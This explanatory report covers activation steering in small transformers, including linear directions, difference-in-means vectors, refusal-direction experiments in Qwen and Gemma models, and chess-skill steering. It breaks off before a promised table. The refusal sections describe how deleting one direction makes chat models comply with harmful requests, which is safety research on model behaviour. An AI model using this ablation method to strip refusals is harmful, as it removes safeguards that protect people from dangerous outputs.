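# Single-Direction Steering in Small Transformers: When It Suppresses a Learned Behavior and When It Fails to Produce One

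## What a direction is, and the ways to edit along it

Activation steering changes a neural network's output by editing its internal state while it runs. The weights, the numbers the network learned in training, stay the same. Most of the work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. The simplest version uses a single direction. Researchers look for a direction in the model's internal state that correlates with some behavior, then either push the state along it or remove the part of the state that lies along it.

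People use such edits either to stop a behavior the model has learned, such as declining to answer, or to produce a behavior on inputs where the model would not normally show it. Producing a behavior is not just the reverse of stopping one, and some of the difference is visible in the arithmetic before anyone runs an experiment.

### The residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or, in some small models, single characters. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A typical layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it.

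*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Each token position has one such vector at every layer, so a description of an edit has to include the layer and the positions as well as the direction. The vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

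Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so an edit in the middle of the stack can affect all the layers above. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, rotate the weight matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically. So there is no particular reason to expect any single entry of the vector to represent a concept. If a concept has a simple representation, it is a direction, which may involve all the entries at once.

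### Why a concept might be a direction

A direction here is a vector v of length one in the residual stream. The component of an activation h along v is the dot product v·h, which measures how far h extends in that direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that these components track concepts. For example, there would be a direction for positive sentiment, and the component along it would be large when the text is positive and small when it is not.

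The idea is older than transformers. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its appeal to word vectors from 2013, in which "king" minus "queen" came out roughly equal to "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed step led from male to female anywhere in the space. For transformers, *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives a compact form of the hypothesis:

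h = b + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

Here b is the same for every input, each v is a direction representing a concept a person could name, and each α is the amount of that concept in the current input. The formula treats the directions as nearly perpendicular, so changing one amount barely affects the others.

How close concept directions are to perpendicular is an open question. A model has to keep track of far more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions, and a 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions. The usual explanation is superposition, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes as packing in more features than there are neurons by letting their directions overlap. This overlap means that steering one concept can also change another. If v = (1, 0) carries one concept and w = (0.6, 0.8)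 another, then adding 3 units along v also raises the component along w by 1.8. The model's later layers will respond to that unintended change too.

Lee and colleagues separate a strong version of the hypothesis (every feature a network uses is a direction) from a weak one (some are). The strong version has known counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute because any feature that isn't a direction can be treated as an exception. The researchers therefore want each claim to specify a model, layer, feature and dataset. A small transformer that learned the board game Othello shows why the choice of feature matters. Linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from the activations, distinguished black pieces from white with 62–75% accuracy. Probes trained to distinguish "my piece" from "your piece" reached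 99%, which showed that the model represented the board linearly, by whose piece it was rather than by color.

A probe of this sort shows only that information is present, not that the model's later computation uses it. Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often conflates these two claims. To test whether the model uses the information, one has to change the activation and watch the output.

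### Finding the direction

The most common recipe is the difference in means. Take a set of inputs with some property and a set without it, record the activations at one layer and position, average each set, and subtract:

d = (mean of h with the property) − (mean of h without it)

The vector d is the difference-in-means vector, and dividing it by its length gives the direction v. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) note in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that the direction of d is the line along which the two averages differ, and its length is the distance between them.

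Suppose, in two dimensions, that inputs with the property give (3, 5) and (3, 3), and inputs without it give (0.5, 4) and (−0.5, 4). The averages are (3, 4) and (0, 4), so d = (3, 0) and v = (1, 0). The second coordinate varied within the first set for reasons unrelated to the property, and averaging removed that variation.

The number of examples used to compute a vector varies widely. Arditi and colleagues averaged over 128 instructions of each kind. They computed a candidate vector for every layer and for each of several token positions at the end of the prompt, then kept the one that did best on held-out prompts. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, built a chess-skill vector from 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation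 Engineering*, used a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", with no averaging.

A post by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, partly explains why a difference of averages is the right thing to add. The experimenter's labels may not match the model's internal concept; a set of "true" sentences, for instance, may reflect human misconceptions. The post assumes only that some linear readout of the model's concept predicts those labels better than a constant guess would. For the usual kinds of loss function, that readout must then have a positive dot product with d, so a step along d moves it the right way. For any other direction, one can construct a readout that meets the same condition but moves the wrong way. This is a good reason to prefer the difference in means when the model's own concept is unknown. But the guarantee covers only the sign of the shift, not its size, and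 it applies to a linear readout at the edited layer, which is many nonlinear steps before the output text.

### Adding, subtracting and deleting

With a direction in hand, addition is the simplest edit:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets how far the edit moves the activation along the direction, and a negative α makes the edit a subtraction. When papers add the difference-in-means vector d itself, α is the length of d. Steering strength is the size of the added vector, and it should be judged relative to the size of the activation. Adding a vector of length 3 to (3, 4), which has length 5, is a 60% change, but adding it to a vector of length 300 is a 1% change. Transformer layers also normalize their input before using it, which is another reason to report strength as a fraction of the activation's norm.

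Deletion, which papers usually call directional ablation, removes the component along v and leaves everything perpendicular to it alone:

h′ = h − v(v·h)

It has no strength to choose. The amount it removes is whatever the input happened to have.

If v = (1, 0), then h = (3, 4) has a large component along v and h = (0.5, 4) has a small one. Deleting the component gives (0, 4) in both cases. Subtracting 3v also gives (0, 4) for the first, but it overshoots on the second and gives (−2.5, 4). No input in the toy data above had a component below −0.5, so the subtraction has put the model in a state that none of those inputs produced, and its resulting behavior may have little to do with the absence of the property.

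This is because addition makes the same change on every input. Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, treat this as the defining feature of difference-in-means steering. Turner and colleagues compare their added vectors to "virtual bias terms" (a bias is a constant that a layer adds regardless of input), and Karvonen adds the chess vector to an actual bias inside the model. Deletion has no such equivalent because its change depends on the input. The change is −3 units on one input, −0.5 on the other, and zero on any input that already lacks the component.

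A third option is to multiply the existing component along the direction by a constant, such as 6. This turns (0.5, 4) into (3, 4), which looks like a success, but it also turns (3, 4) into (18, 4), which does not. It leaves (0, 4) unchanged, as would any other factor, because multiplication can amplify a component or reverse its sign but can't create one that is absent. Scaling can still be useful. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024) reports that rescaling a few whole activation vectors was often enough to flip a prediction between a right and a wrong answer in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

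One can also set the component to a chosen value c with h′ = h + (c − v·h)v, which deletes the component when c = 0.

| Edit along v = (1, 0) | on (3, 4) | on (0.5, 4) | on (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Subtract 3 | (0, 4) | (−2.5, 4) | (−3, 4) |
| Add 3 | (6, 4) | (3.5, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Multiply component by 6 | (18, 4) | (3, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Set component to 3 | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |

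The toy example makes deletion look better than it might in practice, because its inputs without the property average exactly zero along v, and real activations may not. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) observes that whole transformer components have no null output value, so researchers commonly replace their output with zero, an average, or a value from another input, and nothing in the architecture favors one of these. The same problem applies to directions. If the component along v is about 2 for ordinary inputs and about 5 for inputs with the behavior, setting it to zero moves it well below its ordinary value. The formula in *Do You CARE to Generalize?* allows for this by measuring the component from the constant b instead of from zero.

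Addition and deletion also usually act in different places. Arditi and colleagues add their vector at one layer, but they delete the component along it at every layer and token position so that later layers can't write it back. Comparing the two edits therefore often means comparing a single intervention with dozens of them.

### Suppressing and producing a behavior

Suppressing a behavior means making it rarer on inputs that normally trigger it, and producing a behavior means making it appear on inputs that normally don't. In both cases, the output must stay coherent. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as a success only if the behavior has changed as intended and a judge model finds the text coherent.

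The coherence condition matters more when testing whether an edit suppresses a behavior than when testing whether it produces one. An edit strong enough to make the model output gibberish will remove almost any behavior, and without a check on the text this would count as suppression. Gibberish is rarely mistaken for a specific new behavior, so suppression is the easier result to get by accident.

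If deleting a direction suppresses a behavior, that is evidence that the behavior depends on the direction. If adding the direction produces the behavior, the direction is sufficient, at least at that strength and in that place. Neither result implies the other. For example, a behavior can depend on a direction that isn't enough to produce it. Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that stopped refusal when deleted and caused it when added, but that finding is about refusal, not directions in general.

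Even when adding a direction is sufficient to produce a behavior, the model may never produce the behavior that way on its own. Che and Li (2026) warn in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* that a large enough addition can push the component along the direction beyond the values it takes on ordinary inputs and trigger computations the model does not normally use.

Redundancy can make it hard to tell from a deletion whether a model depends on a piece of information. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives the example of a model that stores the same fact y twice, so that h = (y, y). Deleting the first coordinate leaves (0, y). The behavior collapses if later layers read the first coordinate, even though the fact is still there, and doesn't change if they read the second. Jiang found signs of such copies in networks of four layers and 128 dimensions trained to track how deeply brackets nest.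 Deleting the direction a probe had found reduced task accuracy by close to a third, but a fresh probe could still read the depth from the transformer's first layer as well as before. So a change in behavior after a deletion shows that the model was relying on that direction, but the model may still use the information even if nothing changes.

An experimenter needs only the direction to delete a component, but to produce a behavior they must also choose an amount to add, and that amount has to suit inputs that start at different positions along the direction.

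### What counts as small

There is no agreed definition of a small language model. *Language Models for Materials Discovery and Sustainability* (2025), a review, suggests a range from millions to a few billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but allows that an 8-billion-parameter model can also count as small. In this report, "small" means up to about 3 billion parameters. That includes Jiang's transformers at roughly 830,000 parameters, Karvonen's chess models at 25 and 50 million, GPT-2-XL at 1.5 billion, which Turner and colleagues steered, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the two models Wang and colleagues studied.

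Researchers use small models partly because they are cheap, but mostly because they allow more control. Elhage and colleagues began with transformers of at most two layers because they wanted to understand the simplest case first. *Pico* (Diehl Martinez, Africa and colleagues, 2025) offers a set of small models for changing the architecture or training and directly observing the effect on behavior. A narrow setting such as chess also makes behavior easier to check. Karvonen trained the chess models from scratch on 16 million games, one character per token, and so could check whether they were merely repeating games they had seen. Researchers can measure coherence by whether moves are legal and skill by the win rate against a chess program, so neither measure depends on someone's opinion of a text.

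The drawback is that the findings may not generalize. Lee and colleagues caution that evidence for a linear direction in one model does not guarantee that a model with different training data or a different architecture has one too, and a chess model with a 32-character vocabulary is very different from a chat assistant.

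## Refusal: one direction that works both ways

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and the models usually do so in stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Experiments on refusal are a large part of why researchers expect steering to work in both directions. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models, ranging from Qwen 1.8B and Gemma 2B to a model with 72 billion parameters. In every one, they found a direction that suppresses refusal when removed and produces it when added.

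The researchers first looked for a "refusal circuit", the particular neurons and attention heads responsible for refusal, according to an April 2024 post previewing the paper, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. The search gave them a rough outline and little insight, so they turned to directions instead.

### From prompts to candidate vectors

The averages use 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and another 32 of each form a validation set for choosing among the resulting vectors. The harmful instructions come from public safety-testing collections such as AdvBench, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday requests.

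The comparison uses activations at the post-instruction tokens, the short fixed sequence that the chat template adds after the user's words to close the user's turn and open the model's. These tokens are the same for every prompt, so any difference in activations there between harmful and harmless prompts must come from what attention has carried forward from the instruction. They are also the last positions the model processes before it writes its first word.

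*COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) follows the same procedure and computes a candidate vector at each of the last five of these positions in every layer. A 24-layer model such as Qwen 1.8B therefore has 120 candidates.

### How one candidate wins

Arditi and colleagues run three checks on each candidate using the validation prompts. The first two use a quick stand-in for refusal, the probability that the model's first token is one that typically opens a refusal, such as "I" or "As". They express this as log-odds, so a score of zero means a refusal opener is as likely as all other tokens combined.

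1. Delete the direction on harmful prompts and record the refusal score, which should fall.
2. Add the vector on harmless prompts and record the refusal score, which should rise.
3. Delete the direction on harmless prompts and measure how far the next-token probabilities move, using KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). This should stay small.

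The selection procedure rejects a candidate if adding it leaves the average score on harmless prompts at or below zero, or if the KL divergence reaches 0.1. It also rejects candidates from the last fifth of the layers, because a direction that close to the output could work just by blocking the word "I". From the remaining candidates, it selects the one whose deletion lowers refusal the most.

The procedure selects the vector that best suppresses refusal, as long as its ability to produce refusal clears a threshold. If the final vector is better at suppressing refusal than at producing it, the selection rule may explain some of the gap.

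### The two tests are not mirror images

The final test of suppression uses harmful prompts and the test of production uses harmless ones, which is unavoidable. "The direction works both ways" also describes two quite different operations. Deletion and addition both apply at every token position, but Siu and colleagues describe deletion as acting at three points in each layer, which would mean 72 edits per token in a 24-layer model, compared with one for addition. Later experiments compare deletion at one site with deletion at all of them.

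Adding the difference-in-means vector moves the harmless mean exactly to the harmful mean at the layer and position where the researchers computed the vector. The April post used a slight variant that sets the component to its average value on harmful prompts. The two versions performed about equally well, because the component was already close to zero on most harmless prompts. In both versions, the later layers receive a component within its natural range, at least at that position. But the edit also applies to all the other tokens in the prompt and the reply, where a value typical of the end of a harmful prompt may not be typical.

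The near-zero component on harmless prompts also helps to explain why deletion does so little damage there, whereas subtraction would overshoot.

### Results in models under 3 billion parameters

Arditi and colleagues tested suppression on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a benchmark that covers ten categories of harm. In Qwen 1.8B and Gemma 2B, as in the larger models, deleting the direction reduced refusal of these instructions, and adding it produced refusal of ordinary ones. The group also found that the models predicted ordinary text about as accurately after deletion as before, which is good evidence that deletion had not simply broken them.

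A 2026 replication, *Single Direction vs Low-Rank Refusal in Small LLMs*, retested Qwen 1.8B and found that the best vector, from layer 15, brought compliance to about 91%.

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same procedure on an even smaller model, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and on several larger ones. They tested 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and measured the share of replies that opened with a refusal phrase. For each model in the table, they computed the vector from that model's own activations.

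| Model | Refusal of harmful prompts, before → after deletion | Refusal of harmless prompts, before → after addition |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | 0.85 → 0.04 | 0.03 → 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 0.98 → 0.00 | 0.02 → 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.98 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 0.99 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base model | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.01 → 0.59 |

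Each cell is based on 100 prompts, so differences of less than about ten points don't mean much, but most of these are far larger. Deleting the direction from the half-billion-parameter model nearly eliminates its refusals, and adding it makes the model refuse about two-thirds of harmless prompts. Suppression is therefore the more complete effect, and Gemma-2-9B has the same pattern.

In the last two rows, adding the direction produced refusals more clearly than deleting it suppressed them. The fine-tuned Llama model had learned from example conversations but had not gone through the later training stages of the Instruct version. Adding its direction made it refuse every harmless prompt, but it still refused 79% of the harmful ones with that direction deleted. The direction was therefore sufficient for refusal but mostly unnecessary. The base model, which has had no chat training, refused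 too rarely for there to be much to suppress, but addition raised its refusal rate from almost zero to 59%. Both models have 8 billion parameters, so they show nothing directly about small ones, but they do show that two-way control can fail even for refusal, and even when researchers pick the best of many candidate directions.

### What a refusal score can miss

All these rates depend on matching strings. Siu and colleagues point out that a scorer that checks for "I" as the first token will count "I can do that!" as a refusal and miss a reply that begins "Here's why I cannot help". Matching longer phrases is safer but still misses some refusals. The April post gives an example from Gemma 7B with the refusal direction added. Asked to describe why gamification matters in education, the model replied that gamification "is not appropriate for educational purposes" and could be harmful. The post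 presents this as induced refusal, and most readers would probably agree. But the reply contains none of the phrases on the keyword list that Du and colleagues use, so their scorer would have counted it as an ordinary answer. Production rates based on such lists could therefore be too low.

In tests of suppression, a keyword scorer would count gibberish as compliance. Arditi and colleagues therefore add a safety score, from a separate model that classifies each reply as safe or unsafe. Gibberish should count as safe, so if deleting the direction lowers both the refusal score and the safety score, the model must be giving real answers to at least some of the harmful requests.

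It is also unclear how much the direction controls beyond the first word. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studied three small models, from the Qwen3, Gemma and Llama families, and examined which tokens each refusal direction would promote if it fed straight into the output. These included "As" for Qwen3, "Regret" for Gemma and "I" for Llama, all plausible first words of a refusal. A single intervention along the direction raised the rate of refusal openers to 100% in the Qwen3 and Gemma models. A direction that only promoted those words would have the same effect, and the model might then complete the refusal because it had begun one. This explanation is less likely for the vectors of Arditi and colleagues, because they exclude the last layers and because some replies, like the one on gamification, turn down the request without a stock opening.

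Siu and colleagues select a direction without using output words. They add each candidate direction on harmless prompts and measure how closely the resulting activations match those of unedited harmful prompts. They then delete it on harmful prompts and compare the result with unedited harmless ones. They choose the candidate with the highest combined similarity. In models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, this steered about as well as selection by refusal tokens, which suggests that the original result does not depend on the particular words in the scoring list. Their rule still favors candidates that work both when added and when deleted.

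### What the selection does to the claim

Arditi and colleagues selected one direction from a hundred or so candidates, so their result shows that this model has at least one direction that suppresses refusal when deleted and produces it when added. They call their work an "existence proof" and allow that better ways of extracting the direction may exist. Because the final tests use new prompts, the selected direction's success is not a fluke of the validation set. But it is little evidence of how well a typical candidate would work, or a vector computed at a convenient layer without a search.

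*Single Direction vs Low-Rank Refusal in Small LLMs* found that in Qwen 1.8B, the vectors from early layers differ considerably from one another, and the direction stabilizes only from about layer 14. More than half of the model's layers come before that point, so a vector from a randomly chosen layer would probably be quite unlike the one from layer 15.

The selection rule also excludes the cases most useful for comparing suppression with production. A candidate that stopped refusal perfectly but could not cause it would fail the second check and not appear in the final results, so the 13 successes don't show how common such one-way directions are.

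In the April post, an earlier version of this work, the group chose each direction only for how well it suppressed refusal, and the same direction could still produce refusal. So the two-way result in these models doesn't depend on having screened directions for their ability to produce refusal. But each direction was the best suppressor out of many candidates, so whether the average candidate also works both ways remains an open question.

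In a second experiment, Du and colleagues took the refusal vector from the base version of Qwen1.5-0.5B and applied it to the chat version, for which it had not been selected. Deleting this direction cut refusal of harmful prompts from 0.85 to 0.13, close to the 0.04 achieved with the chat model's own direction. Adding it raised refusal of harmless prompts only from 0.03 to 0.27, against 0.68 for the chat model's own vector. The researchers describe the transfer as unsuccessful, which is fair for addition but understates the effect of deletion. Steering strength may partly explain why addition did worse. The effect of addition depends on the vector's length, and a base model that seldom refuses may well yield a shorter vector, whereas deletion uses only the direction. In any case, an imperfect direction was good enough to suppress refusal in this half-billion-parameter model but not to produce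 much of it.

The selection also doesn't establish what the direction represents. The two sets of prompts differ in harmfulness, and the model refuses in response to that difference. According to the April post, the directions may represent "harm" or "danger", or may not match any concept a person could name.

### A one-person replication with a random control

If refusal falls after a direction is deleted, the cause might be that particular direction or just the disturbance from deleting something. Leung (2026), in *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, repeated the experiment on a single consumer graphics card and ran every test again with a random vector of the same length. Leung also set the standard for success before running any model. The edit had to change the refusal rate by at least 0.5 from its starting level, and by at least 0.25 more than the random vector did.

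The suppression test was not run on the first model, Gemma 3 1B. At baseline, the model refused only about 40% of the harmful prompts, below the 50% minimum Leung had set, so there was too little refusal to suppress. Whether it has a refusal direction is therefore still unknown. The test needs a model that reliably shows the behavior, which small chat models may not do.

Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct refused every harmful prompt before any edit. Deleting the direction chosen from layer 14 lowered the refusal rate to 0.00, while deleting a random direction left it at 1.00. On harmless prompts, adding the chosen direction raised the refusal rate from 0.16 to 0.84, while adding the random one gave 0.09. Leung then drew a new sample of prompts and recomputed the direction. Deleting it left refusal of harmful prompts at 0.12, compared with 1.00 for the random control, and adding it raised refusal of harmless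 prompts to 0.94, compared with 0.19 for the control.

The random control is more informative for addition than for deletion. Adding the random vector changes the activation by as much as adding the refusal vector, because the two have the same length. Deletion removes the activation's component along a direction, regardless of the vector's length, and in a space of about 1,500 dimensions the component along a random direction is typically under 3% of the activation's norm. Deleting a random direction therefore changes the activation much less than deleting the refusal direction, along which harmful prompts have a large component. The control shows that not every deletion stops refusal, but it doesn't rule out that a different change as large as deleting the refusal direction would also stop it.

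Leung claims only that one direction is enough to both increase and reduce this model's refusals, and warns against concluding that refusal *is* one direction. That caution fits work published since 2024. For example, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them has much the same effect.

Refusal may also be an unusually easy behavior to steer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* tested a direction for whether the model's answer was correct in Qwen3-1.7B, the same model whose refusal openers went to 100%. Pushing activations either way along this direction had no consistent effect.

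## Chess transformers: skill is easier to lower than to raise

A refusal can start with a few stock words, so adding one vector in the right place may be enough to trigger it. But a strong chess move depends on where every piece stands and what the opponent threatens, and a vector that is the same for every position can't contain that information. If steering makes a model play better, the ability must already have been in the network. Karvonen's chess models are a good place to look for this because a chess program can measure their strength over thousands of games.

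### How the models represent skill

The smaller model has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the larger has 16 layers and 50 million. Both have a 512-dimensional residual stream and were trained only to predict the next character in game records from Lichess, a public chess site. They never receive the rules or a picture of the board, yet 99.6% of the smaller model's moves and 99.8% of the larger model's are legal.

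Weak and strong players make different moves, so estimating the players' skill should help a network predict the next move. Karvonen looked for such an estimate with a linear probe on activations from turns 25 to 35. The first version predicted White's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, with an average error of 150 points, but a probe on an untrained network was off by only 215 because most players in the data have similar ratings. Karvonen then tried the simpler task of distinguishing players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time in the 16-layer model and 88.6% in the 8-layer one, compared with about 70% in untrained networks.

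That gives two ways to build a skill vector. One is the difference in means between strong and weak games. The other is the probe's weight vector for "high skill" minus its weight vector for "low skill". Karvonen reports that the difference in means worked better in every skill test, but the figures support this only for raising skill. In the 8-layer model's harder test, described below, the win rate was 31.3% with the difference in means and 24.7% with the probe's vector. For lowering skill, the probe's vector reduced win rates slightly more. The main results use the difference in means.

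### What adding and subtracting did

Too large an edit makes these models output illegal moves and then random characters. Karvonen therefore required that more than 98% of moves stay legal after steering, the chess version of the coherence check. Each model, steered or not, then played 5,000 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at its lowest level, roughly 1300 Elo. A draw counted as half a win. Half of the tests began from the normal starting position and half from the position after 20 random moves.

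| Model and board | Win rate without steering | With the skill vector added | With it subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard | 69.6% | 72.3% (+2.7 points) | 11.9% (−57.7) |
| 8 layers, standard | 49.6% | 54.8% (+5.2) | 5.5% (−44.1) |
| 16 layers, random opening | 16.7% | 43.2% (+26.5) | 5.9% (−10.8) |
| 8 layers, random opening | 15.7% | 31.3% (+15.6) | 3.6% (−12.1) |

In ordinary games, subtracting the skill direction leaves the models with almost no wins, while adding it raises their win rate only slightly. The gains are probably real, since the sampling error on a difference between two sets of 5,000 games is about one percentage point, but they come from the best of several settings Karvonen tried.

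After a random opening, addition changes the win rate more than subtraction does. This is partly because a model that wins 16.7% of its games can't lose more than 16.7 percentage points. The usual Elo formula removes this limit by converting a win rate p into a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)). In ordinary games, the 16-layer model gains about 25 Elo points from addition and loses about 490 from subtraction. After a random opening, it gains about 230 and loses about 200. The 8-layer model gains about 35 and loses about 490 in ordinary games, and gains about 155 and loses about 280 after a random opening. Skill is therefore much easier to lower than to raise in ordinary games, but this difference mostly disappears after a random opening.

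The two edits also differed in size. In the 8-layer model, Karvonen added 0.1 times the vector at each of four layers but subtracted 0.2 times the vector at each of five. In the 16-layer model, the multiple was 0.1 for both edits, but addition used five layers and subtraction fifteen. The total subtracted was therefore 2.5 times the total added in the smaller model and 3 times in the larger one. Karvonen chose the settings that worked best for each purpose, so a larger addition presumably didn't help. Still, the table compares the best edit found in each direction, and a comparison at equal strength might show a smaller difference.

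### Almost any damage lowers a win rate

One bad mistake can lose a chess game even if a player's dozens of other moves are good. A random edit to the network, unrelated to skill, would therefore also lower its win rate.

The 98% rule doesn't exclude this. If exactly 98% of moves were legal, more than half of all 40-move games would contain an illegal move. At the unedited 16-layer model's rate of 99.8%, about 8% would. An edit could also make most moves bad while keeping them all legal.

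Neither Karvonen's paper nor the blog post that preceded it, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, reports a random-direction control, which would help test whether subtracting the vector simply damages the network. The table gives some evidence against pure damage, because adding the vector also disturbs the network but made play slightly better. The added amount was smaller, though, so this only partly substitutes for a control. The large drops in win rate show that subtraction makes the models play badly. It is unclear whether they play like weaker humans or like damaged networks, because Karvonen's win rates can't distinguish the two.

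In another board-game model, it was easier to disrupt the output with a random vector than to make a specific change with a meaningful one. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) took a language model trained on a game with X and O pieces and computed a difference-in-means vector between boards where X moves next and boards where O does. The researchers added multiples of this vector at each of six layers, but the output never switched between an X move and an O move at any layer or strength. Random vectors of equal size did disrupt the output once they were extremely large.

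### Editing a piece off the board

Karvonen's second experiment is harder to pass by accident. It starts with a position and the piece the model is about to move, say a white pawn on c2. A separate linear probe for each square predicts which piece stands there, with up to 99.6% accuracy per square. Karvonen subtracts the c2 probe's vector for "my pawn" from the residual stream. The game record stays the same, so it still implies a pawn on c2. The model then produces five moves, and Karvonen checks whether they are legal on a board without the pawn.

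Across 5,000 positions, only about 41% of the unedited models' moves were legal on the altered board, mostly because the models kept moving the missing piece. The edit raised this to 92.0% for the 16-layer model and 90.4% for the 8-layer one.

The 16-layer model's edited moves were legal on the real board only 85.4% of the time, so they fit the imaginary position better than the one in the game record. Random damage wouldn't explain this difference. Part of the lost legality on the real board is therefore a sign that the edit worked. For example, a queen move to c2 is illegal if a pawn of the same color stands there, but legal once the edit removes that pawn.

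After the edit, about 8% of the 16-layer model's moves were illegal even on the altered board, while the unedited model almost never makes an illegal move on the real one. In heat maps of the probe's output, removing the c2 pawn also made the other white pawns less distinct. Some of the failures come from using one strength for every position. When Karvonen searched for a suitable strength for each position, about 98% of moves were legal. But automatically calculating the strength needed to bring the probe's output to a fixed target did 1 to 2 points worse than subtracting the same amount each time.

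*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026) reports a similar result in a separately trained 12-layer chess transformer, so the method isn't limited to Karvonen's two networks. Its linear-probe edits succeeded 88% of the time by a measure based on the probability of legal moves. Karvonen's version, though, only removes pieces. Adding the "empty square" vector as well as subtracting the piece's vector lowered the success rate, and the test never requires a model to act on a piece that isn't in the game record.

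Even a chess direction that has a larger effect than a random one may not control what its label suggests. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* examined a 270-million-parameter chess transformer's direction for absolute pins, which are positions where a piece can't move without exposing its own king. Editing along this direction changed the model's estimate of who was winning. But an edit of the same size had a larger effect along a nearly perpendicular direction for a broader concept, a king lined up with an enemy rook, bishop or queen. The edits rarely changed the recommended move. Changing a game score or a choice of move is therefore a stricter test than shifting an internal estimate.

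### No room above normal play

Karvonen attributes the small gains in ordinary games to a limit on the models' chess ability. The players in the training data average 1,690 Elo, while the best model plays at about 1,500, according to the blog post. When a model predicts the next move in an ordinary game, it is therefore already imitating someone better than itself. Steering it toward even stronger players changes whom it imitates but can't supply chess knowledge it lacks.

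This ceiling is on the model's ability, since the win rate could still have risen by 30 to 50 points. In ordinary games the models already play about as well as they can, so adding the direction on the standard board hardly counts as an attempt to produce a behavior.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar asymmetry in a network that isn't a transformer, a convolutional network of 3.5 million parameters that learned to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner, so in new mazes the network sometimes heads for that corner and ignores the cheese. The researchers computed a "cheese vector" as the activations with cheese in the maze minus the activations for the same maze without it. Across 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made the network much less likely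 to turn toward the cheese, while adding it had no effect. Subtraction often had the same result as hiding the cheese, which suggests that addition did nothing because the network already had the information that cheese was present. But adding a second vector, for the top-right corner, drew the network toward the corner, while subtracting it didn't keep the network away. So suppression isn't always easier, even within one small network, and a ceiling effect can't explain the result for the corner vector.

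### Skill hidden by a bad opening

If the ceiling explanation is right, addition should help much more when a model is playing below its ability. The random openings test this. Twenty random moves look like the work of very weak players, so a network trained to continue the game record should follow them with more weak moves. On this account, the 16-layer model drops from 69.6% to 16.7% because it is predicting weak play, not because it can't handle an unfamiliar board.

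Karvonen ran the skill probe on 4,000 games with random openings, and it classified 99.4% of them as low-skill. That fits, but it is weak evidence on its own because the probe was trained on ordinary games and had only two output classes, so it might classify any unusual game as low-skill.

The steering result is much better evidence. Adding the skill vector raised the 16-layer model's win rate by 26.5 percentage points, half of the drop caused by the random opening, and the 8-layer model recovered a little under half of its drop. This is hard to explain as damage, because a disturbance unrelated to chess would have to make a network play much better by luck, so the lack of a random-direction control matters less here than it does for subtraction. The component along the skill direction presumably starts low after a random opening, as the refusal component does on harmless prompts, and adding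 the vector moves it back toward its values in normal games.

The other half is unexplained. According to the blog post, the models may generalize badly to such odd positions, or a better edit might recover more.

### Maia-2 and what steering leaves behind

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with retraining on the same positions in Maia-2, a small chess network with two transformer blocks. Maia-2 predicts the move a human of a given rating would make. It receives the rating as an input, so researchers can make it play like a beginner or an expert without changing the board. For the study, the team collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating but finds the best move at higher ones.

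The knowledge behind those moves also seems to be present at low ratings. Linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece on a particular square, averaged about 96% accuracy, with almost no difference between ratings.

To bring out the better moves, Jiao and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation into 16,384 features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each concept, they found the features that best signaled its presence and multiplied them by a factor between 2 and 20. They also tried the same with random features and, separately, retrained Maia-2's output layer, which turns the final activation into a move. The table gives the share of positions in which the network chose the best move.

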